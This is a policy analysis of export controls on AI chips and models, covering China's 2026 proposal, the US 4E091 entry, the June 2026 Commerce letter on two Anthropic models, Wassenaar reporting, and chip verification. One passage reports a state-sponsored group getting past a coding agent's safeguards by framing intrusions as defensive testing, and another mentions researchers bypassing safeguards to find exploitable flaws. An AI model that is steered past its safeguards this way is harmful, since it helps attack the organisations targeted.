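China published its own draft a month before the American entry disappeared. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The catalogue is separate from China's dual-use control list. Comments were due by 15 November, and the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the measure as a proposal on 20 November. But one part took effect on 16 October, requiring exporters to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology, although the scope of both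 the list and the registration duty is unsettled.

| | US entry 4E091 | China's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Created January 2025, never enforced, removed November 2026 | Proposed October 2026, not final on 20 November |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ training operations | 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking in certain capabilities |
| What needs a licence | Weights | Core technologies, including weights, source code and architecture |
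| Published models | Exempt | Exempt |
| Other exemptions | Weaker closed models, and limited fine-tuning of published ones | Use online or through apps, and lightweight versions on a user's device |

Parameters here are the model's weights, so the second Chinese criterion limits size and covers different models from the limit on operations. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 2 trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens of training text. But many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the rule counts only that fraction. A model that has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs only 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. It would not have needed a licence under the American entry but needs one under the Chinese entry.

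A model's size is also easier to check than the number of operations used to train it. An official who has the model file can count the weights, but has to rely on the developer's records for the training operations.

The Chinese proposal would do little to stop exports of open-weight models, for which Chinese developers are best known. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size limit, but would be exempt because its weights are already public. The treatment of new open-weight models is less clear. Akin reports that technologies are exempt once they have entered the public domain, but also that the ministry listed "open-sourced technologies" among the cases that might get "automatic authorization". Developers may therefore need some form of approval before they publish.

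### How better training erodes a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train models of the same ability with fewer operations. If the number falls by a factor of g each year, a model that needs C operations today will need

C ÷ gᵗ

after t years. Suppose officials in 2027 are worried about a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and suppose the number needed to match it halves every year. (The rate is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple.)

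| Year | Operations needed to match the 2027 model | Covered by a limit of 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 2029 | 1 × 10²⁶ | Yes, just |
| 2030 | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |

If the number of operations needed fell to a third each year instead, the equivalent model would drop below the limit after about fifteen months. On the quickest recent timetable, a Wassenaar proposal takes longer than that to take effect in the EU, at twenty months from submission. Even at the slower rate, by the time European exporters had to comply, a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to do what would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁶ when a government submitted the proposal.

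Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, training a new model on a stronger model's answers. An entry would have to specify whether the operations used to train the stronger model count too.

Faster and cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they let more companies afford 10²⁶ operations for ordinary products. By 2030 the entry might cover a supermarket's shopping assistant and miss a model as capable as the one that worried officials in 2027. Raising the limit would exempt the shopping assistant but also more of the capable models, and lowering it would do the reverse. Russia would also have more reason to block a lower limit.

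The sliding exemption in 4E091 sometimes helps the supermarket, but it doesn't help with the dangerous model. It doesn't always help the supermarket because it also compares models by the number of operations used to train them. A published model trained efficiently with 5 × 10²⁵ operations might match an older closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶. The closed model would stay under control even though anyone could download an equally capable one.

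China's top-ten criterion avoids the problem by measuring what models can do relative to one another. It keeps up with the frontier without amendment, and a model cannot escape it by being trained efficiently. But it would be difficult to put in a Wassenaar entry. The members would have to agree on a ranking, and a model's position could change between the signing of a contract and the transfer of the file. A developer might also keep a model out of the public tests that rankings depend on. And the criterion would always cover ten models, regardless of how many are dangerous.

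### The letter of June 2026

Most customers of the leading closed models never receive the weights. They send questions to the developer's servers and read the answers, and this access can be enough for a serious attack without the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it linked to China, had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group got round the safeguards by presenting the work as defensive security testing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the software did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, although only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

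Seven months later the US government tried to license online use directly. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed a letter to Anthropic about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was on general release with safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available to a limited group of customers with some of those safeguards lifted.

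Anthropic would now need a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals inside the United States and its own foreign employees. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another US company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

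Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The US encryption and hacking-tool rules are less strict for most allies than for adversaries, but the letter made no such distinction and applied to nationals of all 41 other Wassenaar members.

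On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington to have the order set aside. Its developers in Canada had lost access at once, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for a group the government had approved.

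On 30 June the government withdrew the requirement for both models after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, it had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). Legion then dropped its case (Sawicki, 7 July 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court had ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

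The government therefore got commitments from one company within eighteen days, far faster than any list amendment, but its action also caused a worldwide shutdown and a good deal of suspicion. BIS regularly sends confidential "is informed" letters of this type, typically to tell a chip supplier that it needs a licence for a particular customer in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It also reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, with which it was already in dispute over military use of its models. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, objected to "the government picking the customers."

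### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate rule lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern. But the rule is about military intelligence in a few countries, so it is a strange basis for cutting off a legal software company's developers in Canada.

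Commerce also had to show that the models were controlled technology. US rules use the same "required" test as Wassenaar, and the letter did not identify any listed item whose development, production or use required the models. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the deemed-export rule gave the order "at least a facially plausible legal framework". A deemed export requires the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, and the larger dispute is about what counts as a "release". The rule probably applies if an engineer in California gives a German colleague a copy of controlled weights. It is less clear whether it also applies when the colleague types a question into a chatbot and reads the answer.

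BIS's own guidance suggests that letting customers use a model online does not export it. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter, BIS advised that using software over the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model.

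The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a customer who asks a model enough questions obtains part of what its weights contain. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this with its models. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary programs. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet US rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

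The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is a good one, though distillation may be easier for a well-funded laboratory. A practical difference between them also weakens the government's case for a blanket control. Someone who reverse-engineers a program already has the file and can work unseen, but distilling a model requires sending the provider a huge number of questions, so the provider can look for the pattern and close the account. The risk comes from a few heavy users, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer with one question.

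The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, which Harvard Law Review discusses. Under this theory, a single answer could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the argument about release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. Working attack code written for a foreign customer, for example, might fall under the entry on intrusion software. But Lutnick's letter covered the models, not individual answers, and a provider can't classify an answer before the model has produced it.

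Anthropic had a possible defence in the exemption for published software, since Fable 5 had been open to the public. But the public had received the model's answers, not the software. To argue that offering access to Fable 5 counted as publishing it, a lawyer would have to come close to accepting the government's view that access transfers the model.

Commerce also could not have relied on 4E091, which covered only weights. The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, but BIS was not enforcing it. The Treasury's sanctions powers apply to services more clearly, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. However, the statute that grants those powers bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued in its lawsuit that the models and their answers were such materials.

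Congress could settle much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have power over remote access. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes write one only to remove doubt, but this bill is stronger evidence because BIS itself had asked for it.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips did not settle the status of online models. With 4E091 gone, the United States has no listed control on models or their weights, though it could send another letter at any time. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could instead use a holding category in its list and publish the technical parameters that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models were likely to need a licence.

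China has taken a clearer position. Under its proposal, foreigners could use a restricted model through an app or an online connection without an export licence, but the developer would need one to install the model on servers abroad. A company in Shanghai could use such a model to answer questions from customers in Brazil, but could not copy the weights to a data centre in São Paulo without permission. The proposal would ban the export of models that are trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and provided as services. As Akin describes it, the exemption for online use covers only restricted models, not prohibited ones.

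### Writing an entry for models

A Wassenaar entry for models would need a definition of export that 42 legal systems could apply. China's definition would be easier to adopt because it covers the transfer of weights. A developer knows when it copies a file to a server in another country, and the members already treat an electronic transfer of technology as a risk whatever the medium. To cover online use as well, the members would have to agree on what a customer receives, which American lawyers cannot agree on even under a single country's law. They would also have to decide how to treat foreign employees. The June letter shows that this decision matters, since a developer may have to lock out some of the people who built the model.

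The text would then need a measure of which models it covers, a choice that is only partly technical. A limit on the number of operations used in training is precise, but it depends on records that only the developer has. It can also become too low as ordinary models use more computation, or too high as developers achieve the same abilities with less. A limit on model size is easy to verify but exempts small models with dangerous abilities. Tests of what a model can do come closest to the actual concern, but the members would have to choose them and update them as models improved, and developers could hardly be sure of a result until they had finished training.

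The members would also have to define publication. A developer may post its weights but forbid some uses or users in the licence, and under 4E091 the status of such models depended on the licence terms. The definition would matter because open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones that exempting them and any weaker models could leave little under control.

SIPRI suggests a narrower approach, in which governments could add entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, at Wassenaar or in the EU, with parameters that help exporters classify the software and training data behind them. China's proposal contains several entries of this kind. It would restrict voice-recognition and translation systems above set performance levels, and systems that detect synthetic media with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes that the system finds). Officials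 can evidently set numerical thresholds for a single task, but they would still have to name the test, because a face-recognition system that scores 98% on passport photographs may do much worse on pictures from a street camera.

Narrow entries are probably the most that the members could agree on. They would be useful against companies that sell finished surveillance products, but less useful against general-purpose models that can do the same task. If an entry covers any software that reaches the 98% threshold, it will eventually include ordinary models that recognise faces among thousands of other things, and so affect their civilian buyers. Limiting the entry to software specially designed for the task would avoid this, but a police force could then buy a general model and adapt it after delivery.

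SIPRI also proposes steps that do not require a new control list entry. Governments could say which end uses of AI should trigger a control, such as fully autonomous weapons, and publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed". Years of international discussion have not produced an agreed list of military AI uses that are too dangerous to supply. Governments could also extend their controls on military end use to more destinations and buyers. This would cover a general model without any technical threshold, provided that the exporter knows or finds out how the buyer intends to use it.

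## Carrying out controls without inspection

No international official checks whether Wassenaar's members apply the controls they have agreed on and written into national law. Licensing officers, customs officers and exporters' own staff apply them in each country, and governments learn about one another's decisions mainly from the reports they exchange. Controls on AI chips would depend on the same people and reports.

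### From order to delivery

Suppose a German company receives an order from a cloud company in Bangkok for 50 servers with a total of 400 H100s. Its compliance staff find the chips on the EU control list, check the buyer's name against sanctions lists and ask the buyer for a signed statement of where the servers will go and who will use them. The licensing office reads the statement, may ask the embassy or the intelligence services what they know about the buyer, and decides whether to grant a licence. At the airport, customs officers compare the licence with the shipping papers and occasionally open a crate. Once the servers are in Bangkok, German officials can visit them only if the buyer and the Thai government agree.

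Most of the facts in this process come from the buyer, through a seller who wants the order. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) include advice on enforcement and on the internal programmes that companies use to check their own sales. Members' licensing and enforcement officers also meet once a year, according to NTI. But nobody audits whether governments follow the advice.

*Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the four regimes often lacked the basic information to tell whether their controls worked. Members reported licensing decisions late or incompletely and did not always know when or how the others had adopted an agreed control.

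### Reports on refused licences

If Germany refuses the Bangkok order, the cloud company can try a supplier in Japan. How much Japanese officials would know about the refusal depends on the regime.

Wassenaar's members report licence refusals only for sales to non-members. For most dual-use items, they send totals twice a year. The suggested format covers the destination, the list entry, the number of licences and units refused, and the reason, but not the buyer's name. For items on the two stricter tiers, members report each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60, and identify the buyer, any intermediaries and the stated use.

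AI chips would probably be on the basic tier. If Germany refused a licence to export 400 chips to Thailand, Japan would eventually learn of the refusal, but might not learn which company had applied. If Japan then approved the sale, it would not have to tell Germany, because members must report such approvals only for items on the stricter tiers.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group have a "no undercut" rule. If one member has refused a sale, another member must consult it before granting a licence for that sale.

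| | Wassenaar, basic tier | Wassenaar, stricter tiers | Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use items | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How members report a refusal | In totals, twice a year | Individually, within 60 days | In individual notices | By sharing it with the other members |
| Before another member approves the same sale | No duty | No duty | It consults the member that refused | It consults the member that refused |
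| After it approves the sale | No duty | It tells all members within 60 days | Covered by the consultation | Covered by the consultation |

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group never decide on a licence together, so consulting another member does not give it a veto, according to the group's description of how it works, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Japan could hear Germany's reasons and still approve the sale. But it would hear them before the goods left Japan, and Germany might know something about the buyer that Japan did not.

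The rule has gaps that would matter for chips. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) apply it only to an "essentially identical" export, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee. A chip smuggler can quickly register a new company to become a different consignee, while a laboratory that wants a fermenter can't easily change its identity. The rule also excludes refusals under a catch-all control. If Germany used its catch-all to stop a shipment of unlisted H20s, a similar rule at Wassenaar would not oblige Japan to ask Germany why it refused.

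It also fails if the first government doesn't report its refusal. GAO confirmed that the United States, which had pressed for stronger regimes, had not reported 27 of its own refusals.

Wassenaar's members could adopt a no-undercut rule without a treaty, as the other two groups did. Russia's membership does not rule this out in principle, because Russia also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on its rule in 1992, though relations between the members were much better then. To be useful for chips, the rule would have to cover the basic tier, and the reports would have to name both the company and the people behind it.

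### The same entry in different countries

The Wassenaar text lists what to control, and each government decides how to control it. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, applies most of its military and dual-use controls to every destination except the United States. A listed laser can therefore go from Toronto to Detroit without a permit. Sending the same laser from Munich to Detroit requires authorisation, though the EU's standing authorisation for close partners usually covers it.

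For items on the Very Sensitive List, members have promised only "extreme vigilance", under conditions each member sets for itself. The United States took this to mean that exporters of these items should lose most of the usual licensing exceptions, except for some sales to the EU, Japan and Canada (*The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*). Another member could keep the same promise by having a senior official read each application.

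Governments have differed most over intrusion software. After the EU adopted the 2013 Wassenaar entry, Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to police forces and intelligence services, one licence for more than 40 countries. The American draft of May 2015 was based on the same text but was much stricter. That July, hackers published the company's internal emails, which showed that its customers included several repressive governments. Italy withdrew the broad licence in March 2016 and told the company to apply separately for each sale outside the EU, although the Wassenaar entry had not changed. The leak, rather than a report from another member, had exposed how Italy was applying the entry.

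In 2009 France withdrew from the footnote that calls the dual-use list a reference list, which left only Russia and Ukraine.

### Suppliers who work beside inspectors

Nuclear suppliers' groups are as informal as Wassenaar, but they can rely on a treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material is subject to safeguards, the system of inspection and accounting run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The main exporters soon formed the Zangger Committee to agree on which equipment the rule covered. They decided that the committee would be informal and its decisions would not be legally binding, according to documents collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

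The Nuclear Suppliers Group went further than the treaty. In 1992 its members agreed to supply reactors, fuel and similar items only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, present and future. The rule exempted states that the treaty defines as nuclear-weapon states. The group calls its list of these items the Trigger List because exporting them triggers the inspection requirement.

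The members of an informal group had no inspectors, so they made another organisation's inspections a condition of sale, which is a useful precedent for AI. Tightening the condition later was not easy. Pretorius (2013) describes how South Africa, which had accepted stronger inspections early, became the main objector in 2009 to requiring them of anyone who wanted to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology. The members eventually adopted stricter guidelines by consensus, after South Africa insisted on changes to the text.

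The Australia Group works alongside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspect declared sites and investigate alleged violations. Wasil and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't punish anyone itself. It reports to its board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council.

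Neither organisation supervises the exporters' licensing offices. GAO describes Russia's export of nuclear fuel to India as a clear violation of its commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the group had no way to enforce them. Nuclear and chemical controls therefore depend on trust in the exporting countries, just as Wassenaar's do. Unlike under Wassenaar, however, someone other than the buyer can check what happened to the goods.

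### How much the inspectors add

Inspectors have missed a good deal. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that came to light in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded by creating its dual-use list, because existing controls had not stopped Iraq from buying unlisted machines and using them to make equipment on the Trigger List. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

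In the Iranian case, inspectors turned an accusation into a finding that other governments could act on. An export control regime can't do this. If a German official suspects that the servers in Bangkok have gone to China, and the cloud company says they haven't, no neutral body exists to settle the dispute.

The Australia Group's history allows a rough comparison. It controlled chemicals from 1985, but the convention that created the OPCW did not enter into force until 1997. In the late 1980s a network of Western companies helped to build a chemical weapons factory at Rabta in Libya. According to Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, this led members to tighten their controls considerably. The group also controls biological items, and it has kept those lists up to date although there is still no biological inspectorate. Its enforcement officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers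 meet to exchange cases. So a supplier group can function without inspectors. Boese, in *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, notes that experts inside and outside government credited the regimes with setting standards and keeping dangerous goods from some governments. It is much harder to say whether the group also stops weapons programmes, because nobody inspects for secret biological ones.

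My best reading of this record would be unsafe to turn into a percentage, but two things seem fairly clear.

Inspectors deter cheating at sites a country has declared and add credibility to evidence others have found. They are much worse at finding sites nobody has told them about.

An AI inspector would also have less to check than the IAEA does. The nuclear treaty forbids most states from building a bomb, so if an inspector finds that plutonium is missing, there may be a violation. No treaty forbids a state from training a large model, even for its army, so an inspector of exported chips could check only the terms of the licence, such as whether the chips are still in Bangkok and whether the declared customer uses them. The exporting government could do much of this itself.

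### Smuggled chips

The most widely cited estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The report estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These figures rest largely on reported deals and other indirect evidence because nobody can count the smuggled chips directly.

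The width of the range matters more than the median. Ten thousand chips would not fill the 16,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, while 140,000 H100-class chips, if gathered in one place, would fill almost nine such clusters. At the low end of the range, the controls leaked a little. At the high end, they failed to keep China from large-scale training. Two governments could reasonably disagree, from the same evidence, about which had happened.

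Court cases give firmer evidence about methods. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the US Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the contents and destination. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At about $30,000 a chip, the case involved roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

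In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They said the group used a Tampa company that presented itself as a property business, and that officers stopped two further shipments of newer chips. A licensing official who checked the company's line of business might have become suspicious, but smugglers who falsely describe their goods never apply for a licence.

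Enforcement resources are small compared with this trade. BIS had about $191 million for all its work in fiscal year 2024, not much more than the value of the goods in the Texas case. Grunewald and Fist found that BIS had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australia. Other Wassenaar members have their own officers, but few of them have reason to prioritize AI chips.

When BIS tightened its rules in November 2026 for the five countries it considers prone to diversion, it published no country-by-country evidence for that judgement, according to the Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The evidence may be secret, but without seeing it, other governments cannot easily judge whether to do the same.

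### Copied weights

Chip smugglers leave traces because they have to buy the chips, pay someone to carry them and connect them to a large supply of electricity. Each chip also has a serial number, so a chip that was meant for Bangkok but went to Shenzhen can be identified as missing.

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The 800-gigabyte file in the earlier example would take about an hour and 47 minutes to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. The thief can encrypt the file first, so that anyone monitoring the connection sees only one of the many large transfers a data centre makes. Customs officers play no part in this, and the developer's security staff may be the only people who could notice the theft. If they don't, the government may never know.

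The developer can slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same file takes more than a week to leave, while text answers are small enough to pass easily. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it promising to keep weights inside a highly secure, closely monitored data centre. Once a file has left, though, no one can show that every copy has been deleted, so a licence condition that requires a foreign customer to delete the weights after two years would depend almost entirely on trust.

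### Assurances and site visits

Governments have two long-standing substitutes for an inspectorate, one of which is an assurance from the buyer. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, a supplier should obtain a statement of how and where the buyer will use the item, and a promise not to use it for nuclear explosives. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure the right to approve any transfer of the item to a third country. For the most sensitive nuclear exports, the promise has to come from the buyer's government.

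The United States considered something similar for chips in March 2026. A draft seen by Reuters, which The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes, set conditions by the size of the installation:

| Size of installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
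| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Possibly investment in US data centres, or security guarantees |

The Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing new rules and said it wanted to build on its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia had already given government assurances to buy advanced chips. BIS's November rule relies instead on suppliers and data-centre operators to check their customers.

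Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion but called its licence requirements too broad. He said their worldwide reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The investment condition supports his concern, because investing in a data centre in Ohio doesn't show where chips in Bangkok have gone. The other conditions are more useful, because a government that has made a commitment has a reason to watch its own companies, and the exporting country can refuse the next order if it doesn't.

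Site visits could be cheaper than they sound. Suppose an operator has declared 16,000 chips and an inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random by serial number. If a fraction f of the chips has gone, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 800 of 16,000 chips (5%) are missing, checking a random sample of 60 will reveal the problem about 95% of the time. If only 80 are missing, it will do so about 26% of the time. A one-day visit can catch a large diversion, but a patient smuggler who takes a few chips from each of many sites would probably escape detection.

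### Registers and location checks

The sampling method needs a list of where each chip should be. Manufacturers already have serial numbers and sales records, which a government could use to start a register. There is no common international register, but the monthly reports that American suppliers now file on some shipments would be a start. Resales are the weak point, because the register would depend on owners reporting them.

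Servers in known places could also check where a chip is. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, a server sends the chip a message and times its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 2 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

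The smuggler can also cheat by extracting the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies and putting it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which then answers in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that location checks probably need better chip security than existing products have. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country its chips were in. An honest operator can use it to prove that its chips have not moved, but a smuggler will not install it. Location checks also can't show who is using the chips remotely.

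### Hardware that measures its own use

More ambitious designs would check what a chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, but they separate working tools from ideas more carefully than most policy proposals do.

The tools that are ready to use mostly rely on records that cloud companies already keep, such as bills, chip-hours and power use. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are.

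A meter on the chip, which would count its operations and perhaps stop it at a licensed limit, is still only a design. In one version, engineers would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the circuits would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, so space is not an obstacle. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

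Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the firms had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips without meters would still be running. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence, as with the seals that IAEA inspectors use. But someone would have to check for that evidence in person, so the hardware would not replace visits entirely.

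### Adopting the substitutes without a treaty

| Measure | Exists today? | Could an informal regime adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Government assurances | Yes, for nuclear exports and some chip sales | Yes, as a common condition for licences |
| Site visits | Yes, by national officials and on a small scale | Yes, where the host country agrees |
| Register of chips | Only as separate company and government records | Yes, but members would have to share commercial data |
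| Location checks | As optional software, with secure versions still to come | Yes, as a licence condition or a feature named in a list entry |
| Meters on the chip | No | Later, as a technical feature, once manufacturers can supply it |

None of these strictly needs a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group introduced its assurances through guidelines that members apply under their own laws, and Wassenaar's members could do the same if they all agreed. A location check would suit the Wassenaar list because the check is a property of the chip. An entry could set a higher performance limit for chips with a secure location check. Manufacturers would then have a reason to develop one, and some civilian buyers would no longer need a licence.

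A treaty would add the right to inspect even when the other side objects. Members of an informal regime can only threaten to stop selling chips to a buyer that refuses a visit. That threat is strong against a cloud company that plans to expand, but weak against a shell company that has already resold its only order. It also has no effect on chips that a country makes for itself. To verify limits on each other's training runs, the main case Scher and Thiergart have in mind, the United States and China would need a separate agreement on access to each other's data centres.

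Wassenaar would also be an awkward place to keep a register of chips, because Russia would see the location and customers of every large AI installation.

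## States outside the regimes, and civilian demand

Many AI chips reach their buyers without passing through a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Nvidia designs its chips in California. The contract manufacturer TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, where other companies build them into servers and ship them to customers in countries such as Malaysia. Neither Taiwan nor Malaysia is a member. Among members, only the United States has a legal basis for controlling such a shipment, because it claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

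### The supply chain and the membership list

| Stage | Main suppliers in member states | Main suppliers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making chips | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (United States) | Chinese makers of less advanced machines |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Huawei (China), and the Israeli design teams of American companies |
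| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Chinese makers that are trying to catch up |
| Chip manufacture | Samsung (South Korea), Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant (United States) | TSMC (Taiwan), SMIC (China) |
| Large data centres | The United States, with smaller shares in Europe, Japan and India | China, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Brazil |
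| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (United States), Mistral (France) | Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek (China) |

Regime members have the most control over chipmaking machines. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the United States and China depend on foreign lithography and Taiwanese factories.

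The United States and China dominate the last two stages. They hold about 90% of the world's computing power for frontier AI, and every model in the top fifty is American or Chinese, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The other 41 Wassenaar members share the remaining tenth with the rest of the world. A common list of models would therefore add little to what the United States can do alone, and it would leave out China, the only other large supplier.

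A common list of machines would add much more. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), a commentary from the institute that produced the smuggling estimate, notes that the American chip controls of October 2022 could not work properly without Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. It contrasts this with the 1970s, when the United States dominated commercial nuclear energy and could keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing certain nuclear facilities.

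### Outsiders who copy the lists

Several governments outside the Arrangement put its lists into their own law, often by way of the EU's version.

| State | Part in the supply chain | Controls of its own |
|---|---|---|
| China | Every stage, with less advanced machines | An export control law since 2020 and its own dual-use list |
| Taiwan | Makes the most advanced chips and many AI servers | A list that follows the EU's, and licences for sales to named companies |
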